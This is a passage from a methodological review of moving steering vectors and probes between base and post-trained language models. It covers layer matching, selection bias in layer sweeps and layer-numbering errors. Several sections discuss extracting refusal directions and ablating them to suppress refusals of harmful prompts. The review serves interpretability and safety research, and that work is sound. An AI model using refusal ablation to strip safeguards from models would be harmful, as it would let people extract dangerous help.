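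Researchers can also vary the format used to extract the vector. Testing vectors from plain dialogue and from the template in both formats doubles the number of cells in the table, but it can show whether a transfer failed because of the extraction format. If the base model writes gibberish in the template, the researcher should leave that cell empty rather than count it as a failed transfer.

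## Matching layers in Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5

A researcher who has matched the prompts and the steering strength still has to choose a layer. Checkpoints of one model have the same number of layers, so most studies extract a vector at layer k of the source and add it at layer k of the target. This is a reasonable default, but layer k may no longer have the same function in both checkpoints.

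Post-training can move a computation to a different layer, as in the earlier example where a direction works at layer 12 of the source but only at layer 16 of the target. It can also leave the computation in place but change the directions that later layers respond to. The vector then fails at every layer, and trying more layers only makes a chance success more likely.

Inserting a vector too late usually does more harm than inserting it slightly too early. A vector added at layer 12 stays in the residual stream unless later blocks cancel it, so it can still reach layer 16, although by then it may be a smaller part of an activation with a larger norm. A vector added after the layers that respond to it cannot affect them.

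### Comparing layers in Gemma 2

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared models without assuming that layers match by number. They ran 2,048 texts through two models and recorded the activation at each text's last token after every layer. For each text at each layer, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the other texts whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They scored a pair of layers, one from each model, by the average share of these ten neighbours that the two layers had in common. Unrelated layers would score about 0.5 per cent on average.

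Scoring every pair of layers produces a grid. If layers match by depth, the high scores lie along its diagonal. Wolfram and Schein found this pattern in every pair among 24 models, including models from different companies.

One of the pairs was Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version. On web text, each of the 42 layers closely matched the same layer in the other checkpoint. On prompts from an instruction-following benchmark, the late layers were much less similar. A researcher who checked the layers only on web text would conclude that they all correspond, and might then steer the model on instructions, where the late layers don't correspond.

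Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may handle functions that instruction tuning targets, or that Google may have trained only those layers. If a computation had only moved to another layer, a late layer of one checkpoint should match a different layer of the other. Wolfram and Schein instead describe a loss of similarity, which suggests that the representations changed.

The score is a limited guide to steering. It depends only on which texts are close together, so rotating all of a layer's activations would not change it. Two layers could therefore score 100 per cent even if a vector copied between them pointed in a meaningless direction. A low score does not rule out steering with a copied vector either, because a single direction can stay the same while most of the representation around it changes.

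Layer matching also depends on the text used. On random strings of characters, different models still had many neighbours in common, but the matches no longer depended on layer depth. Both early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters. A high score for one pair of layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers correspond, unless other pairs score lower.

### Layer sweeps in Llama 2

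In an early study of layers and steering, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. They gave Llama 2 each question twice, once with the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the differences between the activations at the answer letter. They did this at every layer and added each vector to the chat model with a multiplier of 1 or −1.

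Steering worked best around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. These layers are roughly 40% of the way through the models, but concept steering in the Qwen3 base models worked best at about 80%. The best depth for one model or task therefore doesn't reliably predict the best depth for another.

The researchers also added the vector from layer 13 at other layers of the same model. It still worked, and at some earlier layers worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then.

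Activation norms probably explain part of this pattern. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, although they note that norms generally grow exponentially with depth. A vector of fixed length therefore becomes weaker relative to the activations at later layers. This could produce a gradual decline, but it does not easily explain a steep drop within a few layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the constant multiplier could also have distorted their choice of the best layer.

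Finally, they added vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model to the chat model. The transfer was strongest between layers 10 and 15. The cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors generally fell with depth, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. They concluded that post-training had changed the representations less in those layers.

The cosines support this conclusion better than the steering results do. The chat model's own vectors also worked best around layer 13, so transfer may peak there only because the chat model is easiest to steer at that layer. Dividing the effect of the transferred vectors by the effect of the chat model's own vectors at each layer would help separate the two explanations.

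### Moving vectors at every layer in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* is a harder test of layer correspondence because it uses vectors at every layer at once. The researchers froze each model, added one trainable vector after each layer, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They then moved the whole set to a sibling model, keeping each vector at its original layer number.

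The table shows changes in average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percentage points. As before, a normalised gain of 1 means the transferred vectors worked as well as the target's own. "Math" is Qwen's specialised maths model.

| Target | Source | Transferred vectors | Own vectors | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | Base | +9.8 | +10.4 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Instruct | +8.5 | +22.2 | 0.38 |
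| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Base | +1.7 | +3.1 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Math | −1.0 | +3.1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Instruct | +8.7 | +24.4 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Math | +18.0 | +24.4 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | +13.7 | +18.4 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Instruct | +2.3 | +8.3 | 0.28 |

Most of the transfers helped, so copying vectors by layer number often preserves at least part of their effect. However, the normalised gains can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct improved by only 3.1 points with its own vectors, so its normalised gain of 0.55 with the base model's vectors represents less than two points. Transfer from instruct to base had a lower normalised gain, 0.36, but raised accuracy by almost nine points.

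The Llama results also depended on the prompt. The gain of 0.74 comes from a test where both models used a template in ordinary words. When the researchers gave Llama Instruct a template with special tokens, its accuracy without steering was 11.8 per cent, compared with 3.3 in the earlier test. The base model's vectors left it at 11.7, while vectors trained for that model and template raised it to 26.1, so the normalised gain was about −0.01. The weights, transferred vectors and layers were the same as in the successful test, so neither a layer mismatch nor a direction lost in training can explain the difference.

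Steering may also have helped in the plain template partly by making up for a poor prompt. The steered model scored 17.0 per cent in that template, only about five points above the unsteered model's score in the other template.

In separate experiments, the researchers trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. It worked mainly by making answers begin with "To". Appending that word to the prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the gain.

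A vector like this could transfer between checkpoints simply because both use similar output weights for the word "To", so its success would not show that any reasoning mechanism had persisted. The transfer experiment moved vectors at every layer, including the last, so some of its gains may have come from these similar weights. Testing the same opening word in each target would show how much of the gains came from them.

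The single-layer results also show that testing only one fixed layer can make a model seem harder to steer than it is. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B brought accuracy to about 21 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent at layer 22 and 38.2 per cent at layer 25. The researchers traced the dip to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25.

Moving a trained vector by even a few layers may be risky. In Llama Instruct, steering at layer 14 shifted the activations at layer 15 in a direction whose average cosine with layer 15's own trained vector was only 0.29. By layer 17, the cosine was 0.15. Panickssery and colleagues found that their difference-of-means vectors were similar in neighbouring layers, so a small layer mismatch probably matters less for vectors of that kind.

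### How choosing the best layer creates a false transfer

Trying every layer and reporting the best result can avoid the false failures that a fixed layer can cause, but it biases the reported result upwards, even when the vector has no effect.

Suppose a transferred vector has no effect at any of 32 layers, and each measured effect is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about the sampling error of a 10 per cent refusal rate measured on 100 prompts. The largest of the 32 measured effects would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above zero, so the best layer would appear to add about 6 points. The chance that at least one layer would pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level is 81 per cent.

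The bias grows with the size of the search:

| Search | Settings tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| Every layer | 32 | 2.1 | +6 points |
| Every layer at five strengths | 160 | 2.7 | +8 points |
| Every pair of source and target layers | 1,024 | 3.2 | +10 points |

These figures are upper estimates for most real sweeps, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their scores tend to rise and fall together. A researcher can measure the actual bias by repeating the whole search on shuffled labels. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. The main score was the margin of the best layer's probe over classifiers given only information about the question. With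 shuffled labels, searching over the layers produced a margin of 0.6 points on average and 1.3 points at the 95th percentile. Kazei therefore advises against treating margins of about one point as evidence.

The simplest protection is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Raj did. If the vector does nothing, its expected effect on the new prompts is zero, however many settings the researcher tried. Settings for the native vector and the controls need to be chosen and tested the same way. Comparing a transferred vector at the best of 32 layers with a random vector at one layer would favour the transferred vector, and so would fixing the layer only for the native vector.

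Panickssery and colleagues used the same 50 questions to compare layers and to report the effects of steering. They kept these questions out of the data used to build the vectors, but not out of the choice of layer. Choosing the layer this way is unlikely to explain their larger effects, partly because steering effects peaked at similar layers for different behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, for example, the vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The sycophancy vector lowered the corresponding probability from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have raised it, and the choice of layer could easily affect a difference that small.

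Testing on held-out data removes luck from the result, but the researcher still needs a scoring method that can distinguish a refusal from an apology, because a late layer that raises the probability of "sorry" will do so on new prompts as well. The same applies to the layer sweep for backtracking covered in a later section.

### Testing every pair of layers

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) sweeps every layer of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, adding each vector at the layer it came from. In a transfer between checkpoints, this sweep tests only pairs of layers with the same number, so it can find the best such pair but cannot detect a computation that has moved to a different layer.

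A full grid tests every pair of source and target layers, which separates the effect of the source layer from that of the target layer. The researcher extracts a vector at each source layer, rescales it to the target's activation norm at each insertion point, and measures the effect. The invented results below show part of such a grid for a refusal vector, in percentage points.

| Source layer | Into target layer 8 | Into target layer 12 | Into target layer 16 | Into target layer 30 |
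|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +3 | +6 | +7 | +9 |
| 12 | +2 | +5 | +24 | +9 |
| 16 | +1 | +4 | +11 | +10 |
| 30 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +10 |

The largest effect on the diagonal is 11 points, at layer 16. Moving the vector from layer 12 into layer 16 has a much larger effect, 24 points. Vectors from every source layer add 9 or 10 points at layer 30, which suggests a general effect on the output rather than a match between layers. Testing random vectors at layer 30 would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

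The 24-point result does not yet prove that training moved the computation, because the layer-13 vector in Llama 2 also worked better at some other layers of the model it came from. The researcher needs a second grid that puts the source model's vectors back into the source model. If the layer-12 vector works best at layer 16 in both models, training has not moved the computation. If it works best at layer 12 in the source and layer 16 in the target, a shift is much more plausible.

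Testing every pair of layers between two 32-layer checkpoints takes 1,024 tests, even at a single steering strength. Researchers can run fewer steering tests if they first compare the checkpoints' activations, as Wolfram and Schein did, and then steer only at the most promising pairs. The Gemma results suggest that this comparison should use the same kind of prompts as the steering test. With either method, the final pair still needs a test on new prompts.

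### When a layer number refers to the wrong place

Software packages number layers differently, so a researcher can choose the right layer and still record or change another one. Some packages number the embedding 0 and the first layer's output 1, while others number the first layer 0. Entry 24 in a list of saved activations may therefore be the output of the layer that is numbered 23 in a steering tool.

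Kazei describes an error of this type in a test of a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and applied to the post-trained version. The developers specified that the autoencoder takes the activation after the last of the model's 28 blocks, which they number 27. An earlier check had used entry 24 in the saved list, four blocks too early. At that point, the autoencoder explained 82 per cent of the variance, and the cosine between the original and rebuilt activations averaged 0.90. At the correct point, the figures were 50 per cent and 0.72.

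The mistake made a marginal transfer look like a good one, so a high reconstruction score does not confirm that the layer is correct. Measuring the effect of post-training requires comparing the corrected figure with the dictionary's score on the base model at the same point.

The dictionary needed the raw output of the last block, which was missing from the list of saved activations. Choosing the last entry in the list would not have fixed the error, because the software Kazei used saves that entry after the model's final normalisation step. Every other entry after the embedding is the raw output of a block. Kazei had to capture the last block's raw output with a hook, a piece of code that records or changes activations while the model runs.

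The difference between these two points also affects steering. Kazei trained one refusal probe on the normalised activations and another on the raw ones. The probes were 89.4 and 88.9 per cent accurate, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.49. When Kazei added each direction to the raw activation at about 0.9 times the activation's norm, the direction from the normalised activations changed the first word to a typical refusal opening in 92 per cent of cases, and the one from the raw activations did so in 41 per cent. Two studies that both report using "the last layer" could therefore get very different results.

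One check catches most of these errors. The researcher runs a text through the model, records the activation with the steering hook, and compares it with the saved activation used for extraction. The two should agree to within rounding error, and if they don't, the layer numbers or the recording points differ. Running the check on both checkpoints also catches differences between the software used to run them.

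### Many-to-many layer alignment

A grid of single layers assumes that each layer has one best counterpart. Training could instead spread a computation over several layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, allow for this with a method called MATCHA, which builds each target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers:

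mixture for target layer ℓ = Σⱼ aℓⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation at source layer j, and aℓⱼ is its weight. The weights for each target layer add up to 1. For example, layer 12 of the target might draw 50 per cent from source layer 12, 30 per cent from layer 13 and 20 per cent from layer 11. A small network computes the weights from the source's activations, so they can change with the prompt. A second learned step converts the mixture into the target's coordinates. A later section explains how researchers fit such maps.

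The method normalises each layer by its own mean and standard deviation before training. This prevents layers with large activations from dominating the fit.

Sudakov and colleagues tested MATCHA on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One test measured how often a converted activation was closer to the target model's true activation for the same prompt than to its activations for other prompts. For models of equal depth, this happened 83 per cent of the time with MATCHA and 73 per cent with a similar method that paired single layers by relative depth. MATCHA's learned weights roughly matched layers by depth, but each target layer usually drew on several neighbouring source layers.

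They also used the maps to move steering vectors and probes. MATCHA suppressed refusals better than the other transfer methods on three sets of harmful prompts. For these tests, the researchers chose the steering layer and strength on separate validation prompts, which avoids the selection bias described above. The gains for probes were smaller. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for factual errors scored 0.693 with MATCHA and 0.664 with relative depth when the source model had fewer layers than the target. When the source model had more layers, the scores were 0.658 and 0.654.

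In another test, keeping only the most heavily weighted source layer for each target layer made the results much worse. This test exaggerates the need for several layers, because the rest of the map was trained on the full mixture. The comparison with matching by relative depth is fairer, because that method trained its map on single layers. But even there, a mixture may help simply because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and averaging them reduces noise, so the result does not prove that the models spread one computation across several layers.

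Sudakov and colleagues did not test MATCHA between checkpoints of the same model. All seven of their models were instruction-tuned, so no pair included a base model. MATCHA's advantage over relative depth was largest between model families, and Sudakov and colleagues suggest that simpler maps may suit models from the same family. Two checkpoints of one model are even more closely related, so the benefit may be small. An experiment could fit both kinds of map between a base model and its instruct version, then compare them on new instructions and web text, to show whether the late layers of a model such as Gemma 2 need more than a single counterpart.

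## Truthfulness and refusal directions moved from base Llama 3.1 to its post-trained versions

A vector can fail in a later checkpoint even when researchers copy it to the same layer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took a truthfulness direction and a refusal direction from base Llama 3.1 8B and applied both to two post-trained versions. The truthfulness direction worked about as well as the post-trained models' own, but the refusal direction mostly failed. They concluded that post-training preserves the truthfulness direction and changes the refusal direction.

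A difference in norms cannot explain why the base model's refusal vector failed in the instruct model. But the truthfulness and refusal tests used different prompts and token positions, and the refusal vector had little effect on refusals even in the base model. The contrast between truthfulness and refusal is therefore less secure than it appears.

### The truthfulness test

The experiment compared the base model with Meta's Instruct version and with an SFT version trained on the public Tulu 3 dataset. Different developers trained these two versions separately from the same base model, so the SFT version is not an earlier stage of Instruct.

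Du and colleagues used six sets of 164 to 1,496 short statements each, covering city locations, animal classes, element symbols, inventors' home countries, Spanish vocabulary and general science. The truthfulness vector is the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements at layer 12 and the last token of the statement. They chose this layer and token by causal tracing, which involves swapping activations between a true and a false statement and recording where the swap changes the model's answer.

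To steer the model, they gave it four solved examples in random order, two true and two false, each in the form "The city of Kozhikode is in India. This statement is: TRUE". A new statement followed without a verdict. They added or subtracted the vector at the last token of that statement, in layers 8 to 12, and measured how far the answer moved between TRUE and FALSE. In the main text, they describe extracting the vector as part of the four-shot task, but according to their appendix, they extracted it from statements without the four examples. If the appendix is right, the vector is less likely to just push the model towards the word "TRUE".

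They also used the vector as a probe, training it on five of the datasets and testing it on the sixth. The table shows the results in Instruct.

| Test dataset | Accuracy, native probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, native vector | Steering effect, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
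| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base vector also passed the test in the base model, where its effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.83. In the SFT model and in a replication on Mistral-7B, the effects of the base and native vectors differed by at most 0.02.

The steering scores need some care. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For a false statement, the effect is

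(D after steering − D before) / (1 − D before)

with a mirror-image formula for true statements. A score of 1 means a complete reversal. But suppose the model is certain that a statement is false, so that D is −1, and a vector disrupts it so badly that TRUE and FALSE become equally likely. D rises to 0, and the vector scores 0.5 without having conveyed anything about truth. The 0.66 for general facts is not far above that level, while the 0.90 for cities is well above it.

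Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In one published example, the base vector changed Instruct's answer for "The city of Paris is in France" to FALSE with a probability of 1.00, and its answer for "The city of Paris is in China" to TRUE with a probability of 0.94. The native vector produced the same probabilities. A disturbance unrelated to truth would not reverse both answers with such high probability.

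Du and colleagues added the vectors at their original lengths, so the base vector's small advantage on five of the six datasets may only mean that it was longer. The probes do not have this problem because the paper defines them without a fitted threshold, so multiplying every activation by the same factor would leave each classification unchanged.

A separate control supports the view that pretraining creates the direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on the animal statements at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. On a copy with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pretrained model, all four scored 1.

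It is less clear how far the result extends beyond short factual statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that instructions in the prompt change a model's truth directions and how well they generalise. A probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements generalised weakly to factual ones when the prompt contained no instructions, but scored 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to assess truth. The transfer from base Llama to Instruct is therefore evidence of a shared direction for simple facts in one format, and the result may differ for harder statements.

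### The refusal test

For refusal, Du and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. They chose each model's vector, including its layer and token position, using the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. They then tested each vector by adding it at the layer it came from on 100 harmless prompts and ablating it at every layer on 100 harmful prompts.

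The table gives the percentage of replies that began with a refusal phrase.

| Target | Vector | Harmless prompts, vector added | Harmful prompts, vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 1 | 21 |
| Base | Base | 59 | 17 |
| SFT | None | 1 | 99 |
| SFT | SFT | 100 | 79 |
| SFT | Base | 85 | 99 |
| Instruct | None | 0 | 98 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100 | 1 |
| Instruct | SFT | 98 | 36 |
| Instruct | Base | 8 | 95 |

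In the Instruct model, the base vector failed both tests and the native vector passed both. Adding the base vector to the SFT model made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless prompts, but ablating the vector had no effect.

That 85 per cent is hard to interpret. It is higher than the 59 per cent the same vector achieved in its source model. Du and colleagues call this result abnormal and suggest that the SFT model may be more inclined to refuse in general. If so, another disturbance of the same size might also trigger refusals, but the published comparison doesn't include a random vector to test this. The list of refusal phrases also includes "I don't" and "I am not", so a confused reply such as "I don't understand" would count as a refusal.

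They also suggest that DPO reduced this inclination in Instruct. The comparison cannot show that, because Instruct was not trained from this SFT model. The two models have different developers and fine-tuning data, and they also differ in the later stages of training.

### Comparing addition with ablation

Du and colleagues also added the refusal vectors at their original lengths, and they report neither those lengths nor the activation norms of the target models. Adding the base vector to Instruct could therefore have failed only because the vector was too short, even if the same direction would work at a greater length.

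Ablation tests this explanation because it ignores the vector's length. Removing the base direction lowered Instruct's refusal rate from 98 to 95 per cent, a difference of three prompts, while removing the native direction lowered it to 1 per cent. If the base vector had pointed in the native direction but been too short, ablation would have worked, so a difference in length or norm cannot explain this second failure.

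The SFT result also limits how much of the first result vector length can explain. The vector produces 85 per cent refusals in the SFT model, so it is not too short in general. For scale alone to reduce this to 8 per cent in Instruct, Instruct's activations at layer 11 would have to be much larger than the SFT model's. Measuring the activation norms in both models would show whether they are, and would take almost no compute.

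The appendix repeats the tests on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, where the comparison gives a different result. The next table shows each base vector's effect as a percentage of the native vector's effect, calculated from the published refusal rates.

| Post-trained target | Addition | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 85% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 37% | 89% |
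| Gemma 2 9B IT | 10% | 11% |

In Qwen, ablating the base vector reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 85 to 13 per cent, and ablating the native vector reduced them to 4 per cent. Du and colleagues nevertheless count Qwen as a failed transfer that confirms the Llama result. Their claim holds for addition, where the base vector raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3 to 27 per cent and the native vector raised them to 68 per cent. But one would expect a vector with roughly the right direction and too little length to succeed at ablation and fail at addition. Repeating the addition test with the base vector scaled to the native vector's length would show whether length explains the failure.

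The paper reports limited transfer, but the slides from an April 2025 talk describe the base and post-trained refusal directions as very different and say they cannot be transferred for effective intervention. The Qwen figures contradict the slides.

Ablation has a limitation of its own, because it is more sensitive than addition to an error in direction. Suppose the target's refusal signal lies along a unit vector n and has size s, and the transferred vector has a cosine of c with n. Ablation removes a component of size sc along the transferred vector. Only a fraction c of that component lies along n, so the signal falls from s to

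s(1 − c²)

If a transferred vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the native direction, adding it shifts activations along that direction by 30 per cent as much as the native vector would, but ablating it removes only 9 per cent of the signal. At a cosine of 0.7, the figures are 70 and 49 per cent. The near-zero effect in Instruct rules out a purely norm-based explanation, but partial overlap with the native direction could produce the same result.

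Ablation is also a useful test of transfer only if removing the target model's own vector substantially reduces refusals. Removing the SFT model's own vector reduced its refusals only from 99 to 79 per cent, so the base vector had a drop of at most 20 points to match. Removing the same SFT vector from Instruct reduced refusals from 98 to 36 per cent. The vector evidently captures something Instruct depends on to refuse, while the SFT model may have other ways of producing a refusal.

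### A vector that hardly works in its own source

A researcher should check that a vector works in the model it came from before treating a failed transfer as evidence of change. The base refusal vector passes this check for addition but not clearly for ablation. Adding it to the base model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1 to 59 per cent. Ablating it lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 21 to 17 per cent, a difference of four prompts in 100 that could easily be chance.

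The direction may still play a part in the base model's refusals. The base model refuses only 21 of 100 requests, so ablation has few refusals to remove. But nobody has shown that the vector controls refusal even in the base model, so its failure to control refusal in Instruct is weak evidence about what post-training changed.

The low refusal rate also makes it harder to choose a good vector. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes how Arditi and colleagues' method ablates each candidate vector, measures the drop in the probability of opening words such as "Sorry", and keeps the candidate with the largest drop. A good candidate stands out in a chat model that refuses almost all harmful requests, but the differences between candidates are small in a base model that seldom refuses, so taking the largest of many noisy scores may select a poor vector.

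Better base vectors probably exist for at least some models. In the September 2024 experiment, adding refusal directions in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B induced refusals, and ablating the directions reduced refusals.

A similar weakness appears in OLMo 2, a model family whose training stages are all public. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, used 60 AdvBench prompts to extract refusal vectors from five checkpoints of the 1B model. The base checkpoint refused little, and ablating its own vector had a negligible effect. The four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Ablation worked in all four, but less well after SFT than after the later stages.

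The vectors from SFT onwards were closely aligned with the final one, and their lengths largely overlapped across layers. This is better evidence about timing than the Llama comparison, because each checkpoint developed from the one before. It suggests that the large change in OLMo 2 came during SFT, between a base model with no working refusal vector and an SFT model with one. Labunets did not add or ablate the base vector in the later checkpoints, but that would have been a poor test because the vector had no effect even in the base model.

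### Different prompts and token positions

The truthfulness test used the same statements, layer and token position in all three Llama models, but the refusal test did not. Du and colleagues used the official chat templates for the post-trained models and whatever format produced the best output for the base models. For base Llama, this was plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". The selection procedure then chose a token position separately for each model.

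| Model | Prompt format | Layer | Position of the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Plain "User:" and "Assistant:" | 11 | Fourth token from the end |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Official template | 11 | Second from the end |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Official template | 11 | Last |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | Qwen's turn markers | 13 | Last |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Official template | 13 | Last |
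| Gemma 2 9B base | Gemma's turn markers, with altered role labels | 23 | Last |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | Official template | 23 | Last |

The layer numbers match within each family, so they are not an obvious cause of the failures, but the token positions in Llama do not match. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that counting tokens back from the end does not give comparable positions across chat templates, because the text that introduces the assistant's reply varies in length.

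In base Llama's format, the last three tokens are probably a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, which would make the fourth from the end the last word of the user's request. A difference of means taken there includes the difference between the last words of AdvBench requests and those of Alpaca requests. The Instruct vector came from the end of the template, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. Vectors from two such different positions could have a low cosine similarity even without any post-training.

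Ablation transferred well only in the Qwen pair, which had matching turn markers, layers and positions. This suggests that the mismatch in Llama may have contributed to its failure, but three families are too few to establish this. The Qwen model is also much smaller than the others, and its pretraining probably included chat data. Gemma's vectors both came from the last token and still transferred poorly, but its base model received altered role labels.

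The position where a probe is applied may explain why truthfulness and refusal gave opposite results. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes that identify who wrote a text, in six model families before and after post-training. Within the text, base probes worked almost as well on the post-trained models as those models' own probes. The average loss was at most 0.15, measured as the distance between two classes in units of their spread. At the position where the model forms its answer, post-training had reorganised the information. In four of the families, even probes trained on the post-trained model worked less well there on at least one set of texts.

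Du and colleagues extracted the truthfulness vector from within the text and Instruct's refusal vector from the position where the reply begins. The difference they attribute to the two concepts could therefore come partly from the two positions. This remains a hypothesis, because authorship is a different property from truthfulness and refusal. They could test it by extracting the truthfulness vector at the answer position, or by comparing harmful and harmless requests at the same text token in every model.

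### Later evidence on whether the direction moved

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made a comparison similar to the second one. Tsatsos gave Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version the same plain text, without a chat template, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. The 450 prompts included safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

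The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 24 degrees (a cosine of 0.91). A probe trained on the base model separated the two classes slightly better in Instruct than in the base model, scoring 0.925 against 0.908, where 0.5 is chance. Instruct's own probe scored 0.948. On a second set of prompts, the base probe again scored no lower in Instruct than in the base model, where it did only slightly better than a classifier based on the words alone.

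The representation of harmful requests changed little when text and positions were matched. Tsatsos did not steer the models or measure their replies, so this result does not show whether refusal itself changed. The small change in representation does make it unlikely that post-training rebuilt all the processing that leads to refusal.

The same study shows that cosines between raw activation differences can be unreliable. In one Qwen family, Tsatsos found that the raw cosine between the base and successor directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts, because massive activations dominated it. Dividing each coordinate by its normal variation made the cosine stable. The low cosine between base and post-trained refusal vectors in Llama may be correct, but it should be checked in the same way.

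Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) provide the best independent evidence that post-training changes the refusal direction, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training. They kept the training prompts and settings as similar as the methods allowed. In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. SFT with reasoning produced the most distinct direction.

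They divided each vector by the model's average activation norm at that layer, which does not affect these angles. Random variation in the prompts is unlikely to have caused the differences. When they recomputed the directions on resampled prompts, the cosine similarities with the original directions stayed above 0.9, except in early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8.

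But Nguyen and colleagues did not steer one checkpoint with another's vector, and vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted 11 geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals, and found that adding them produced similar refusal rates. The steered models differed mainly in how they worded the refusal. A base direction could therefore have a low cosine with the post-trained one and still induce refusals, as it may have done in the SFT version of Llama.

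The agreement between the SFT and Instruct versions of Llama further complicates the claim. The two models had separate post-training, yet the SFT vector made Instruct refuse 98 per cent of harmless prompts. Similar training data might have led both models to the same direction. Their shared base model might also have contained a structure that made this direction easy to learn, and a vector taken from the last word of the request would have missed that structure.

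### What would settle the refusal claim

The Llama experiment shows that one vector from the base model does not control refusal in Instruct, and that its length is not the reason. Together with the angles that Nguyen and colleagues measured, this makes it likely that the refusal direction changed somewhat. But the experiment did not establish that the vector controlled refusal in the base model, so it does not show that Instruct has lost a direction that did.

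A better test would start with a prompt that makes the base model refuse often. Labelled turns and a short description of a careful assistant might be enough, since a similar description made Pythia-12B refuse every harmful request. The researcher would give this prompt to every checkpoint and extract each vector at the same token, immediately before the reply. The researcher would transfer a vector only if, on new prompts, adding it to its source checkpoint induced refusals and ablating it there removed them.

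The researcher would then add each qualifying vector to every checkpoint at a range of relative strengths, and would also ablate it. Shuffled-label vectors of equal length would serve as controls. A second run with the official chat template would show how much the results depend on the format. OLMo 2 would suit this experiment better than Llama because its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints come from one continuous process.

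The claim that post-training replaced the refusal direction would be much stronger if the base vector passed both tests in the base model and failed both in the later checkpoints at every strength. If it worked in the later checkpoints, the original failure came from how the experiment extracted the vector. If ablating the vector worked but adding it did not, even at matched strength, that would suggest that the later model still depends on the direction but needs another signal before it refuses a harmless request.

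## Two steering tests in a reasoning-distilled Llama

Ablating a refusal vector taken from base Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the base model's own refusals, so the vector's failure in Instruct was hard to interpret. A backtracking vector from the same base model had no effect there, but it worked in a reasoning model trained from that base model. In a separate experiment on the reasoning model, steering along a cognitive-bias direction did almost nothing, although a probe could still find the bias distinction in the activations.

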